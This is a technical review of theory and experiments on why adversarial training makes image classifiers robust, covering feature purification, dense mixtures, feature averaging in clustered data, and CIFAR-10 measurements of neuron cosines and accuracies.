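The detailed proof in the appendix of *Feature Purification* covers values of k from d^0.3334 to d^0.3999, a narrower range than the main text gives. For a million dictionary vectors, this means roughly 100 to 250 active entries, so adversarial training increases the radius that the network withstands by at most a factor of about four. The ratio is k^1.5/√d, and at the top of the range it grows only like the tenth root of d, so a thousand times more dictionary vectors would double it. The exact theorem also leaves a small margin at both ends. It applies to very large d, and the figures in the table only illustrate it.

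Allen-Zhu and Li also analyze ℓ∞ attacks, which change each coordinate by at most ε. After clean training, the network fails at an ε of about 1/k², or 0.000048 in the example. The ℓ2 result gives a lower bound on the ε that the network withstands after adversarial training. Changing each of d coordinates by at most ε moves the input by at most ε√d in ℓ2, so a network that withstands an ℓ2 radius of 1/√k also withstands an ε of 1/√(kd), or 0.000083. This is again 1.7 times the limit for clean training.

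Purified features could do much better than this if each dictionary vector covers only a small part of the image, as a short edge does. If each vector is spread over nine pixels, an ℓ∞ attack of size ε can change its product with the input by at most 3ε, and the sum of the 145 active products by at most 435ε. Reversing an output of 1 would then take ε ≈ 0.0023, about 48 times the limit at which clean training fails.

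### Why simpler models stay fragile

Robustness in this model depends on ignoring small products. Linear classifiers, polynomials of constant degree and the network's *neural tangent kernel* can't do this, and Theorem 5.6 gives a lower bound on their error under attack. Whatever algorithm trains them, an attacker can make them misclassify about half of the inputs or more, which is no better than always answering +1.

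The neural tangent kernel is a simplified version of a network in which the weights stay so close to their random starting values that the output depends linearly on the changes to them. Very wide networks behave roughly like this under some training conditions. For the network in the proofs, it has the form

f(x) = Σᵢ ⟨vᵢ, x⟩ · 1( |⟨wᵢ⁽⁰⁾, x⟩| > b )

Training can change the vectors vᵢ, but the starting weights wᵢ⁽⁰⁾ permanently determine which inputs switch each neuron on. Because these weights are random, whether a neuron switches on depends slightly on every dictionary vector, so it can't indicate whether one particular entry is active. In the full network, it can do so once training has turned the neuron towards that entry's dictionary vector. This kind of robustness therefore requires the first of the three purification conditions, that the weights end up far from where they started.

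Polynomials can shrink small values but can't set them to zero. Suppose the classifier cubes each product before adding them up, and all active entries have the same size, 1/√k, so that cubing doesn't change their relative contributions. In the example, an active product of 0.083 becomes 0.00057, and an inactive one of 0.003, which is pure noise, becomes 0.000000027. Cubing therefore shrinks the noise far more than the signal, but a cube is also three times as sensitive to small relative changes as the value itself, and an attacker who moves the active products can reverse the answer at a radius of about 0.028. That is below the 0.048 at which even the cleanly trained ReLU network becomes vulnerable through its mixtures.

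The inactive products matter more as the dictionary grows, because each remains slightly sensitive to the attack and their combined effect grows with √d. With a billion dictionary vectors and the same noise along each, the cubic classifier would fail at a radius of about 0.008, while a threshold would still protect the network up to about 0.083. A higher power suppresses the noise more, but for any fixed power, a large enough dictionary cancels that benefit.

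In the main text, Theorem 5.6 sets k = 1/d^c for a constant c, which would mean fewer than one active entry per input. This must be a misprint for k = d^c. In the appendix, the perturbation radius is 1/d^c and k can be as small as d^(c/100), so the number of active entries grows with d, as the rest of the theory assumes.

### What the proof leaves open

In practice, people often run adversarial training from random weights. The proof does not cover this case, in which the perturbations change direction while the neurons are still competing for dictionary vectors. The same push might keep the mixtures from forming, since an attack turns towards Mw* as soon as they become noticeable. But the attack could also affect which neurons win. There would also be no cleanly trained version of each neuron to compare with the adversarially trained one.

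The theorem also does not cover deep networks. With a single hidden layer, each hidden neuron's weight vector acts directly on the input, so it makes sense to ask which dictionary vectors it contains. In a deep network, a later neuron's weights act on the outputs of earlier neurons. A small impurity in an early layer could grow or cancel out in later layers, and the theorem provides no way to track it.

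Allen-Zhu and Li also do not prove that adversarial training recovers the exact dictionary. Their guarantees concern the network's answers and the total movement of its weights, so the purified neurons could still differ slightly from the dictionary vectors, as long as the differences do not add up to a direction an attacker can use. The neurons are therefore purer in a sense that matters for robustness, but someone inspecting them could not simply read off the true features.

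The theorem also predicts no loss of clean accuracy. An attacker may always choose δ = 0, so a network with nearly perfect robust accuracy also has nearly perfect clean accuracy. Real networks lose clean accuracy, about 7.6 percentage points on average in Bunzel's compilation. The replacement account explains this loss directly. Supporters of purification need another cause, such as features that are themselves too weak to survive the attack, or networks too small to fit the perturbed data.

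These results depend on data in which the useful features are robust when taken together. For images made of patches that contain both robust and non-robust features, *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) finds instead that adversarial training replaces non-robust features with robust ones.

### Purification in pre-training

In *Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training*, Xing, Lin and colleagues (2024) avoided the question of where training starts by studying only the best possible result, not the path to it. They wanted to explain why a network adversarially trained on one task often stays robust when it is adapted to another.

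Their data follow nearly the same sparse coding model, and their network also has one hidden layer with fixed output weights. Each neuron outputs its value unchanged if that value exceeds a threshold, and zero otherwise. They let each neuron contain up to m dictionary vectors with weights of similar size, and ask how much an attack of radius ε can raise the loss.

The harm a small attack can do depends on which dictionary vectors the attacker can reach. If each neuron contains only one vector, the attacker can change only the active vectors, because the neurons for the others are switched off. If neurons contain several, one active vector switches on the whole neuron and exposes the inactive vectors that share it. The harm is proportional to the length of the list of exposed label weights. With weights of 1 and the numbers from the earlier example, this length is about 12 when every neuron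 contains only one vector and 1,000 when every neuron is switched on.

Xing and colleagues conclude that many different networks nearly minimize the clean loss, including ones with mixed neurons, which have more than one dictionary vector. The adversarial loss of these mixed networks can be about ε√(mk) above its minimum. A network that nearly minimizes the adversarial loss has at most a vanishing share of mixed neurons. Adversarial training therefore favors pure neurons, whichever algorithm carries it out, while clean training does not.

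In this kind of impurity, a neuron contains a limited number of vectors at similar strength. The assumptions exclude the dense mixture. Purifying such a neuron can also change it drastically. Going from four equal vectors to one turns it by 60 degrees, which gives a cosine of 0.5, well below the 0.8 in the second condition. The result therefore supports the claim that adversarial training favors pure neurons, but not the claim that it only has to change them slightly.

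The same researchers extended the argument to contrastive learning. Their network turns each of two inputs into a list of numbers, and the product of the two lists measures how likely the inputs are to be versions of the same thing. The attacker changes one of the inputs.

Suppose the attack makes an inactive feature look slightly active. If the other input in the pair is a version of the same thing, that feature is inactive there too, and multiplying by zero cancels the change. An unrelated input may well have the feature, in which case the change remains. In this analysis, only dissimilar pairs push the network towards pure neurons, whereas in supervised training every attacked input does. As predicted, the adversarial loss for dissimilar pairs grew with the number of features per neuron in a simulation with 1,000 dictionary vectors, about 10 of them active in each input.

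To move to a new task, they keep the hidden layer and train only a new output layer, with clean training. If the hidden neurons are pure, the new classifier is about as robust as this kind of network can be. If the hidden layer comes from clean pre-training, the new classifier may be far more fragile, because some hidden layers with the lowest clean loss contain mixed neurons, which a new output layer can't separate.

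They tested this on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and PGD attacks at an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. Adversarial pre-training began with a clean phase, as in Allen-Zhu and Li's algorithm. They then removed the last layer and trained a new one:

| Pre-training | Training of the new last layer | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 95.5% | 0.1% |
| Clean | Adversarial | 47.7% | 10.9% |
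| Adversarial, with labels | Clean | 84.7% | 42.9% |
| Adversarial, with labels | Adversarial | 83.6% | 48.4% |
| Adversarial, contrastive | Clean | 83.1% | 39.3% |
| Adversarial, contrastive | Adversarial | 80.7% | 46.2% |

With its original last layer, the network adversarially trained with labels had a robust accuracy of 49.5%. Training a new last layer on clean images preserved most of that robustness. Adversarially training only the last layer could not make up for clean pre-training, and it halved accuracy on clean images. The results were similar when the researchers pre-trained on CIFAR-100, a related dataset with 100 classes, and then switched to CIFAR-10.

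The robustness is clearly in the layers before the last one. But a network that had replaced its non-robust features with robust ones would pass on its robustness in the same way, so the accuracies fit both accounts. As more direct evidence for purification, Xing and colleagues show pictures of the first layer's filters, the small weight patterns that the network slides across an image. After adversarial training, individual filters tend to contain fewer colors. Removing impurities would have this effect, but a filter with fewer colors could also be a new feature, and the pictures do not show how far each filter moved from its cleanly trained version.

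## Allen-Zhu and Li's measurements on CIFAR-10 networks

In the experimental part of *Feature Purification*, Allen-Zhu and Li measured how far adversarial training moves a network's features by comparing each neuron with its own earlier version. They trained ResNet-34, which has 34 layers, and the older, much shallower AlexNet to classify CIFAR-10 images.

### Adversarial training from a clean start

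Allen-Zhu and Li ran adversarial training on ResNet-34 both from cleanly trained weights and from random ones, a case their proof leaves out. The ℓ∞ limit was 8/255:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean training | 93.9% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training from random weights | 71.6% | 45.7% |
| Adversarial training from cleanly trained weights | 73.7% | 46.0% |

The two starting points lead to almost the same robustness, so the features from clean training are at least a workable basis for a robust network. But the accuracies would look the same if a long second phase of training had overwritten those features.

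The clean accuracies fit the theory less well. The theorem predicts no loss, but they fell by 20 percentage points or more. The network and training procedure may explain part of the loss, since Mądry and colleagues had reached similar robust accuracy with 87.3% clean accuracy on a larger network.

### Comparing neurons layer by layer

In a deep network, a neuron's weights have meaning only in relation to the layers below. If two neurons in layer 4 swap roles during adversarial training, every neuron in layer 5 has to swap the corresponding weights. The cosine similarity between each layer-5 neuron's old and new weights then drops, although the neuron still computes the same thing.

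Allen-Zhu and Li avoided this problem by testing one layer at a time. For a given layer, the test goes as follows:

1. Take an adversarially trained network and freeze all the layers below the chosen one.
2. Give the chosen layer and all the layers above it new random weights.
3. Train these layers on unmodified images.
4. Continue with adversarial training, and compare each neuron in the chosen layer before and after this step.

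The neurons in the chosen layer therefore receive their inputs from the same frozen layers throughout, so a change in their weights reflects a change in what they compute.

Allen-Zhu and Li report that ResNet-34 fits their three conditions. For most neurons, the weights after clean training and after adversarial training have a cosine similarity of at least about 0.8 with each other, but at most about 0.2 with the random starting weights. Most pairs of different neurons also have a cosine similarity below about 0.2.

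How informative these thresholds are depends on the number of weights in a filter. A filter that covers 3 × 3 positions in 64 channels has 576 weights, and two random vectors of that length typically have a cosine of about 0.03 in absolute value. For such a filter, a value of 0.8 between two stages of training is far beyond chance, and a limit of 0.2 on unrelated neurons is easy to meet. A first-layer filter that covers 3 × 3 pixels in three colors has only 27 weights. The conditions are much less informative for these filters because about 30% of random pairs exceed 0.2.

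After step 3, the robust accuracy was still 0%, even though the lower layers came from a robust network. Clean training therefore makes the upper layers vulnerable again, as expected if it adds mixtures in every layer. Xing and colleagues later found that a robust network keeps most of its robustness when clean training replaces only its last layer, so retraining hidden layers seems to matter. The 0% could also arise without mixtures, if the frozen layers still pass on some brittle information that predicts the label and clean training teaches the upper layers to use it.

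### When to stop

Allen-Zhu and Li stopped the adversarial phase early, once the network's accuracy matched that of the robust network it came from, because neurons may change too much or swap places with further training.

This early stop is a sensible precaution, because the cosine between a neuron and its earlier self doesn't show whether another neuron has taken over its role. But stopping early also favors the result they were looking for, since gradient descent moves weights gradually and a shorter run changes them less. The test shows that a small change to the weights is enough to reach a given level of robustness, but not that adversarial training normally stops at small changes. The network in the accuracy table that started from clean weights may have moved further. To separate swaps from real changes, one could train for longer and then match each neuron with the earlier neuron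 it most resembles.

### What a cosine of 0.8 leaves open

A cosine of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of 37 degrees. If adversarial training rotated a neuron that far only by removing part of it, the removed part could have held 36% of the neuron's squared length. The 0.8 threshold is much closer to the 0.73 in the Gaussian replacement model than to the 0.99 in the purification example.

A neuron can even lose a valuable signal and stay well above 0.8. Suppose that, in data of the kind Tsipras and colleagues analyzed, one coordinate, x₁, equals the label y in 95% of cases and −y otherwise, and 10,000 weak coordinates each have mean 0.03·y and variance 1. A neuron with a weight of 1 on x₁ and 0.005 on each weak coordinate has the right sign about 99% of the time. The weak coordinates together contribute about 1.5·y, with a standard deviation of 0.5, which usually corrects the errors of x₁.

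An attacker who may change every coordinate by 0.06 shifts the weak part by 3, and robust accuracy falls to about 12%. Suppose adversarial training deletes all the weak weights:

| | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron with the weak weights | 99% | 12% |
| Neuron without them | 95% | 95% |

The cosine between the two versions of the neuron is 0.89. This counts as purification under Allen-Zhu and Li's second condition, but the neuron has lost the kind of information that the replacement view is about.

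High cosine similarities still rule out a complete replacement of features. Finding out whether the lost part was useful requires examining it.

### Low-rank updates

The theory makes a more specific prediction about the lost part, because every neuron in the two-layer network picks up roughly the same mixture, (k/d) · Mw*. Stack the weight vectors as the rows of a matrix W. Removing the mixtures changes W by

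ΔW = −(k/d) · **1** · (Mw*)ᵀ

where **1** is a column of ones. Every row of ΔW is the same vector, so the matrix has rank one. With a million neurons and a million inputs, W has 10¹² entries, but two million numbers are enough to describe a rank-one change. If the theory carries over to real networks, a cleanly trained network should become robust through an update of very low rank. In photographs, where mixtures may differ between neurons, one would expect a somewhat higher rank.

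Allen-Zhu and Li added experiments on low-rank updates in their June 2022 revision. Such experiments can show that a few shared directions are enough for robustness, but not that these directions are contamination. The update would also have rank one if every neuron put some weight on the same useful but brittle coordinate and adversarial training removed that weight.

### Rebuilding images and perturbations

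Allen-Zhu and Li used sparse reconstruction to examine what adversarial perturbations contain. They tried to write each image and each perturbation as a weighted sum of as few learned features as possible. An image takes only a small share of the features, as the sparse coding model assumes, while perturbations made against a cleanly trained network take many more.

We can calculate what the theory predicts using the earlier example with a million dictionary vectors. Before adversarial training, the mixtures account for three quarters of the squared length of the gradient that the attacker follows. The 145 active dictionary vectors can reproduce only the remaining quarter, and reproducing 90% would take about 870,000 vectors. Once adversarial training has shrunk the mixtures to about 1% of their size, the same 145 vectors reproduce more than 99.9% of the perturbation.

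The pictures fit this prediction. According to Microsoft Research, perturbations against the cleanly trained network look like random noise, while those against the adversarially trained one look "pure". The researchers also visualized individual neurons. A first-layer filter can be plotted directly as a small colored pattern, but visualizing a deeper neuron requires constructing an image that activates it strongly. In both cases, the pictures become cleaner after adversarial training, and the main pattern remains recognizable.

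However, the density of a perturbation depends on the features used to rebuild it. A non-robust feature unrelated to any robust one would also be hard to build out of robust features, and it could look like noise to a person. The reconstructions therefore support the claims that images are sparse and that adversarial training changes the attack, but they are weaker evidence that the old attack exploited contamination. Pictures of deep neurons have a further weakness because they depend on the gradients of every layer below. These gradients become smoother after adversarial training, so a neuron's picture could improve even if its own weights hardly changed.

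For these deeper layers, Microsoft Research mentions "hierarchical feature purification" as a possible extension of the theorem.

### Other comparisons of robust and ordinary networks

Robust and ordinary networks differ more in some layers than in others. Gavrikov (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness Through the Lens of Convolutional Filters*, compared the distributions of their 3 × 3 filters at each depth and found the largest shifts in the first convolutional layer and the deeper stages. The comparison was between whole populations of filters and didn't follow single neurons, so small changes to many filters could produce the same shift as large changes to a few. But the result is a reason to look at cosines for each layer separately, since a typical value for the whole network could hide the layers where most of the change happens.

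*Clustering Effect of Adversarial Robust Models* (2021) presents correlation matrices for the ten CIFAR-10 classes in VGG-16, another standard image classifier. Adversarial training makes the classes group into animals and vehicles. Purification could reveal these groups by removing noise that had hidden them. Replacement could also produce them if the discarded features were the ones that distinguished similar animals.

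### Robust and non-robust features in the same pattern

The mixtures in Allen-Zhu and Li's theory are made of the same dictionary vectors as the robust features. If real networks work this way, a network that has learned only non-robust features should still recognize images that contain only robust ones.

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon tested this in 2021 in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, though they conceived of the overlap differently. They distinguish non-robust features that respond to artefacts of the dataset from features that respond to a small part of a meaningful pattern, such as a cat's whiskers. The second kind is "entangled" with a robust feature.

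They combined the two experiments of Ilyas and colleagues. They trained one ResNet-50 on adversarial images with random target labels and another on images with fixed targets, and tested both on images rebuilt from the activations of other networks. When the source is a robust network, only its robust features should predict the label. This is the accuracy on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%:

| Network tested | Ordinary test images | Rebuilt from a clean network | Rebuilt from a robust network, ℓ2 limit 1/16 | Limit 1/2 | Limit 1 |
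|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean training | 94.1% | 58.3% | 79.9% | 69.2% | 56.3% |
| Adversarial training, limit 1/2 | 86.5% | 9.9% | 18.2% | 86.5% | 70.0% |
| Random targets | 46.8% | 38.8% | 23.3% | 23.4% | 21.4% |
| Fixed targets | 21.9% | 31.8% | 11.1% | 14.3% | 13.2% |

Fixed targets are again the harder test. Without entangled features, the fixed-target network should do worse than guessing on images that contain only robust features. It beat guessing by 1 to 4 points. The researchers treat this as a lower bound on the contribution of entangled features, because any robust features the network learned reduce its accuracy.

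The margin is small, and it depends on how completely the rebuilding removed everything else. Crawford and colleagues later concluded that rebuilt images still contain non-robust features. On larger photographs in nine animal classes, the fixed-target network scored between 21.8% and 24.4% on images rebuilt from robust networks. The researchers compare these scores with 11.1% for guessing, but that baseline is too low if the classes are as uneven as in Restricted ImageNet.

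The sparse coding model predicts this kind of result because an image rebuilt from pure features resembles an input without noise, and the dense direction Mw* labels such inputs correctly. The experiment can't confirm density, though, because it doesn't distinguish a dense mixture, which contains a little of every pattern, from a detector for a small piece of one pattern, such as whiskers.

The top two rows of the table may matter more for the dispute. The cleanly trained network correctly classified 69.2% of the images whose class is visible only through the features of a robust network with a limit of 1/2. It had not been trained on adversarial examples, so clean training alone taught it to respond to most of what the robust network uses. This supports Allen-Zhu and Li's claim that adversarial training does not have to find new robust features.

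The overlap disappears in the other direction, where the robust network did no better than guessing on images rebuilt from a clean network. A separate cleanly trained network still classified 58.3% of these images correctly, so adversarial training had made the robust network insensitive to predictive information in them. This fits the replacement view, or at least the part about what a network loses.

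### Why a clean start might help

If adversarial training only purifies existing features, it should be easier when the features already exist. Zhou and Pei (2025) based an argument on this idea in *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training*. They combined dense mixtures with another hypothesis from Allen-Zhu and Li, that each class has several features, any one of which is enough to recognize it. For example, a car might be recognizable by its wheels or its headlights. Most pictures show both, but some show only one.

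Suppose a network has learned to detect wheels and has purified that feature. In clean training, it will go on to learn headlights, because they help with pictures where no wheels are visible and do no harm on other pictures. In adversarial training, learning headlights also adds an unpurified mixture that an attacker can exploit in every picture with headlights, including those the network already classified well.

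Zhou and Pei illustrate this with invented numbers. Each feature adds 1 to the score of the right class. The attacker adds 0.9 to the score of a wrong class through a purified feature and 2.4 through a new one. The table shows the probability the network gives the right class under attack. The last column applies their formula to the case where the second feature is as pure as the first.

| Pictures | Share | First feature only | Second feature added, unpurified | Both purified |
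|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show both features | 60% | 52% | 21% | 55% |
| Show only the first | 20% | 52% | 52% | 52% |
| Show only the second | 20% | 0% | 20% | 52% |
| Average | | 42% | 27% | 54% |

Allen-Zhu and Li print an exponent of 2.9 where their formula gives 3.3, which does not change the conclusion. The network would do best with both features purified, but it has to get worse before it can reach that state. A network trained on clean data already has both features, so adversarial training only has to purify them.

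Zhou and Pei turned this into a training method. They start from a cleanly trained network and train its outputs on attacked images to match both the clean network's softened predictions and its own predictions on the unmodified images. On CIFAR-10, the method gave 83.45% clean accuracy and 51.87% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 83.92% and 43.77% for ordinary adversarial training.

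The clean start contributed little to that gain. Without it, clean accuracy was 82.50% instead of 83.45%, and robust accuracy under PGD was 55.72% instead of 56.80%. When Zhou and Pei used a clean network as a teacher in five earlier methods, robust accuracy fell below that of ordinary adversarial training in all five on ResNet-18, but rose above it in all five on a much larger network. They infer that the clean network's predictions are too hard for the small network to learn.

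They did not measure any weights, so their results do not test whether the mixtures exist. Supporters of purification could still use their argument that adversarial training fails to learn some features to explain the loss of clean accuracy. But Allen-Zhu and Li's figures limit how much of the loss this can explain. ResNet-34 lost 22.3 points of clean accuracy when adversarially trained from random weights, and starting from a network that had already learned its features recovered only 2.1 of those points.

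## A network that averages the features of each class

In Allen-Zhu and Li's model, clean training gives each neuron almost the right feature, so adversarial training has little to correct. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) proved in *Feature Averaging* that clean training on another kind of data produces a much larger error. Each neuron learns the average of all the features of one class, although a network with a separate neuron for each feature would be just as accurate and much more robust.

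### Inputs that come in clusters

Suppose a network has to tell even digits from odd ones. Each class contains five quite different shapes, but the labels say only "even" or "odd". The data model is an idealized version of this task. There are k clusters, each with a center μⱼ (a list of d numbers), and each cluster belongs to one of two classes. An input is

x = μⱼ + ξ

where j is a random cluster and ξ is Gaussian noise with variance 1 in every coordinate. The centers are at right angles to each other and have length √d. The noise is about as long as a center, but it spreads over d directions, so along any one center it has a typical size of only 1.

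The network has one hidden layer, with m neurons that vote for the positive class and m that vote for the negative class:

f(x) = (1/m) Σᵣ ReLU(⟨w₊ᵣ, x⟩ + b₊ᵣ) − (1/m) Σᵣ ReLU(⟨w₋ᵣ, x⟩ + b₋ᵣ)

Clean training adjusts the weight vectors and the biases b, starting from tiny random values. The output weights ±1/m stay fixed.

### Two classifiers for ten clusters

To compare the two solutions, leave out the noise, write R for the length of the centers, and give each class half of the clusters. The averaging classifier adds up the positive centers to get S₊ and the negative centers to get S₋, and takes the sign of

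F(x) = ReLU(⟨S₊, x⟩) − ReLU(⟨S₋, x⟩)

At a positive center μ₁, the first term is R² and the second is 0. An attacker moves the input a distance t along S₋ − S₊, a vector of length R√k. This lowers the first term by tR√k/2 and raises the second by the same amount, so F falls to R² − tR√k and reaches zero at t = R/√k.

With ten clusters, that is 0.32R. The attacked input is 0.9 times its own center, minus 0.1 times each of the other four positive centers, plus 0.1 times each of the five negative centers. The coefficients of the positive centers add up to 0.5, and so do those of the negative centers, so the classifier is undecided. Yet the input is only 0.32R from its own center and 1.30R from the closest center of the other class.

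A classifier that picks the nearest center would not be fooled, because two centers at right angles are R√2 apart and an attacker has to move the input half that distance, R/√2 or about 0.71R. Min and Vidal (2025) proved in *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs* that no classifier can withstand larger attacks on such data. They also showed that the most accurate classifier is almost the same as the nearest-center rule, so accuracy and robustness don't conflict here.

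| Clusters k | Averaging classifier fails at | Nearest-center classifier fails at |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71R | 0.71R |
| 10 | 0.32R | 0.71R |
| 100 | 0.10R | 0.71R |
| 1,000 | 0.03R | 0.71R |

Besides using a separate neuron for each center, the network has to ignore small values of ⟨μⱼ, x⟩. If it only adds up ReLU(⟨μⱼ, x⟩) with the right signs, an attacker can reverse the answer at 0.41R by slightly raising all five neurons of the other class. The robust network that Li, Pan and colleagues construct filters out small values with a bias of −d/2 on each neuron, and they prove that it withstands perturbations up to a radius of √d/3.

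### What clean training learns

Their main theorem says that, for large d and after enough steps of gradient descent, the following holds with high probability:

- Clean accuracy is close to 100%.
- Every positive neuron is approximately λ · Σ μⱼ/‖μⱼ‖², summed over the positive clusters, with the same λ for all of them. Negative neurons are the same sum over the negative clusters. All biases stay close to zero.
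- At a perturbation radius of order √(d/k), robust accuracy is close to zero.

Since R = √d, the simple calculation also gives √(d/k), so the scaling agrees, but the constants differ. When the classes have equally many clusters, the attack in the proof has length 4R/√k. For ten clusters this is 1.26R, which is longer than a center. The theorem also requires d to be at least of order k¹⁰, which could mean billions of dimensions for ten clusters. The figure of 0.32R therefore comes from the idealized classifier, not the theorem.

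The averaging starts with the first update. Because the noise vectors have the same length as the cluster centers, a neuron with random weights responds to some inputs from every cluster. The update adds a little of every positive center to each positive neuron and subtracts a little of every negative center. The starting weights are so small that this one step outweighs them, and from then on every positive neuron is active on every positive training input. The neurons all receive nearly the same updates, so none can specialize. The loss also keeps the centers in balance, because a cluster that the network classifies less confidently produces larger updates until the network classifies it as confidently as the others.

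Allen-Zhu and Li make their neurons specialize by raising a threshold by hand. The network here could have learned such thresholds as biases during training, but it did not.

### Earlier proofs of the same weakness

Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, had already proved that clean training leads to fragile networks on nearly the same data. Their theorem holds for networks of any width with both layers trained, and it does not require small starting weights. It assumes only that training reaches a low loss and then continues indefinitely. The limiting network classifies new inputs well, but a perturbation of order √(d/k) along the sum of the centers, each multiplied by its label, reverses its answer. A different network exists that withstands perturbations of size √d/8.

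The same perturbation, up to its sign, works for nearly every input and for every network that training could approach. Perturbations therefore transfer between networks for the same reason as in Allen-Zhu and Li's model, which is that the data determine the perturbation's direction. But Frei and colleagues' proof does not describe the individual neurons.

In *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, Min and Vidal (2024) conjectured that the neurons are class averages. They trained a network of 2,000 neurons on ten clusters in 1,000 dimensions, and all the neurons with large weights pointed along one of the two class averages. Li, Pan and colleagues later proved a version of the conjecture with fixed output weights.

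Min and Vidal also proposed a remedy that keeps clean training but changes the neurons. Each neuron outputs

ReLU(⟨w, x⟩)ᵖ / ‖w‖ᵖ⁻¹

which is the ordinary ReLU when p = 1. Higher powers shrink small values. With separate neurons and p = 2, the attacked input from the ten-cluster example gives 0.9² = 0.81 for its own class and 5 × 0.1² = 0.05 for the other, so the attack fails. The power also changes what the neurons learn, because each input now pulls hardest on the neurons already closest to it. With p = 3, the neurons in the experiment learned the ten separate centers. Min and Vidal (2025) then proved that for p above 2, clean training comes close to the best possible radius, R/√2, if the clusters are tight enough. In their tests, making an ordinary ReLU network four layers deep did not help.

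Results on real images are harder to interpret. When Min and Vidal (2024) trained such networks to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones, robustness rose with p, but the neurons did not learn individual digits. Robustness also improved on the usual ten-digit task, where the classes have no obvious clusters to separate, so at least part of the gain must have another cause.

### Labels that name the cluster

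Li, Pan and colleagues kept the ordinary ReLU and changed the labels instead. Their second network has k outputs, each the average of a few neurons, and learns to predict the cluster of each input. A softmax turns the outputs into probabilities p₁, …, p_k. To recover the two classes, they add the probabilities of the positive clusters and subtract those of the negative ones.

With only clean training, each neuron now aligns with the center of its own cluster. Because the network is trained to predict the cluster, its loss rises when the neurons for cluster 3 respond to cluster 1, even if both belong to the same class. The softmax replaces the missing thresholds because its exponentials make the largest output dominate. The resulting two-class classifier withstands perturbations proportional to √d, however many clusters there are. The proof guarantees only √d/10, or 0.1R, which is less than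 the 0.32R of the averaging classifier with ten clusters, so the guarantee is better only when k is large.

Finer labels do not force the network to separate the features. Suppose the neuron for cluster j points along μⱼ plus the sum of all the centers in its class. At the center of cluster j, the output for j is 2R², the outputs for the other clusters in the class are R², and those for the other class are 0. This network classifies every cluster correctly with almost no loss, but a perturbation of order √(d/k) can still make it misclassify inputs. Gradient descent from small weights happens to find the robust solution instead.

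Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) say in their conference slides that this approach is appealing because adversarial training is slow and people become robust without it, perhaps by learning from much more detailed information than class labels. They suggest that multimodal language models could now supply such detailed labels on a large scale.

### Tests on synthetic data and images

In their synthetic test, Li, Pan and colleagues used ten clusters in 3,072 dimensions, 1,000 training inputs and ten neurons. Each neuron aligned with one cluster center when the network was trained on cluster labels, but with two-class labels it averaged the five centers of its class, having nearly the same cosine with each. The averaging persisted with 50,000 training inputs.

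The averaging depended on a small learning rate and small starting weights, which limits how much it explains about ordinary training. The fragility may be more general, since the theorem of Frei and colleagues does not require small starting weights. Li, Pan and colleagues also let the centers overlap, but only up to a cosine of 0.009. Two random directions in 3,072 dimensions typically have a cosine of larger magnitude, so the test is weak evidence about classes as similar as cats and dogs.

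They also tried adversarial training on the synthetic data, with 50 neurons per class. A training radius of 40 gave the best robustness, close to the theoretical maximum of R/√2 ≈ 39. The neurons partly separated the centers, but less clearly than in the network trained on cluster labels, which was also slightly more robust.

To test this on images, they merged the first five classes of CIFAR-10 into one and the last five into another. They took a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, replaced its last layer with a two-layer network of 30 neurons, and trained only the new layers. These again learned averages from two-class labels and separate features from ten-class labels. However, the ResNet's earlier training may have created the clusters. The same pattern appeared with image representations from CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. This is better evidence that the clusters do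 not depend on CIFAR-10 labels.

Both tests concern clusters inside a network, where a small change to the pixels can cause a large movement that a robust last layer does not protect against. Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*, study the related problem of deriving guaranteed robustness from such clusters.

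Li, Pan and colleagues also trained whole ResNet-18 networks from scratch, with either two or ten labels, and compared their robustness on the two-class task. The networks trained with ten labels had higher robust accuracy under ℓ2 and ℓ∞ PGD attacks, on both CIFAR-10 and handwritten digits. Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues had found a similar benefit in *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) on CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes form 20 larger groups.

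But finer labels have not come close to replacing adversarial training on photographs. Ordinary CIFAR-10 networks learn from all ten labels, and small perturbations still fool them on nearly every image. Each class may have clusters of its own, such as breeds or poses, that would need labels too, but the theory is hard to test this way as long as nobody knows what the relevant clusters are.

More detailed labels may also lower clean accuracy. *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training* (2025) reports that, on four real datasets, such labels improved clean accuracy only when the training set was small. With more data, training directly on the coarse classes worked better.

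### The average direction and the dense mixture

An averaged neuron and a dense mixture both add up many useful features, and in both models an attacker moves the input along that sum. They differ in how much of the neuron the sum makes up:

| | Dense mixture (145 of a million features active) | Feature averaging (ten clusters) |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine between a neuron and its closest single feature | 0.99 | 0.45 |
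| Share of the neuron's squared length outside that feature | 2% | 80% |
| Share of the clean output that comes from the sum | 2% | 100% |

Adversarial training has to split the average into separate features, because removing it, unlike removing a dense mixture, would leave the network with no features at all. Turning an averaged neuron to point at one of its five centers rotates it by 63 degrees, far more than the purification principle allows.

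This does not fit the replacement view well either. Under the definitions of Ilyas and colleagues, the average direction is a useful non-robust feature at any radius above R/√k, but it consists entirely of features that are robust on their own. To become robust, the network has to keep these features separate, but it does not have to give up any information about the class.

Like the dense mixture, the average direction can pass the fixed-target test of Ilyas and colleagues, so passing the test does not distinguish this case from a genuinely brittle signal. In the ten-cluster example, a linear classifier can learn the correct direction, S₊ − S₋, from the relabelled centers when the perturbations are slightly larger than 0.32R.

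Allen-Zhu and Li measured cosines of about 0.8 or more in ResNet-34, which gives some reason to doubt that averaging on this scale is common in real networks. If a neuron averaged just two equally strong features and then specialized in one, its cosine would drop to 0.71. But Allen-Zhu and Li stopped adversarial training early, so some neurons might have separated further with more training.

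## Li and Li's image-patch model, where two kinds of feature compete

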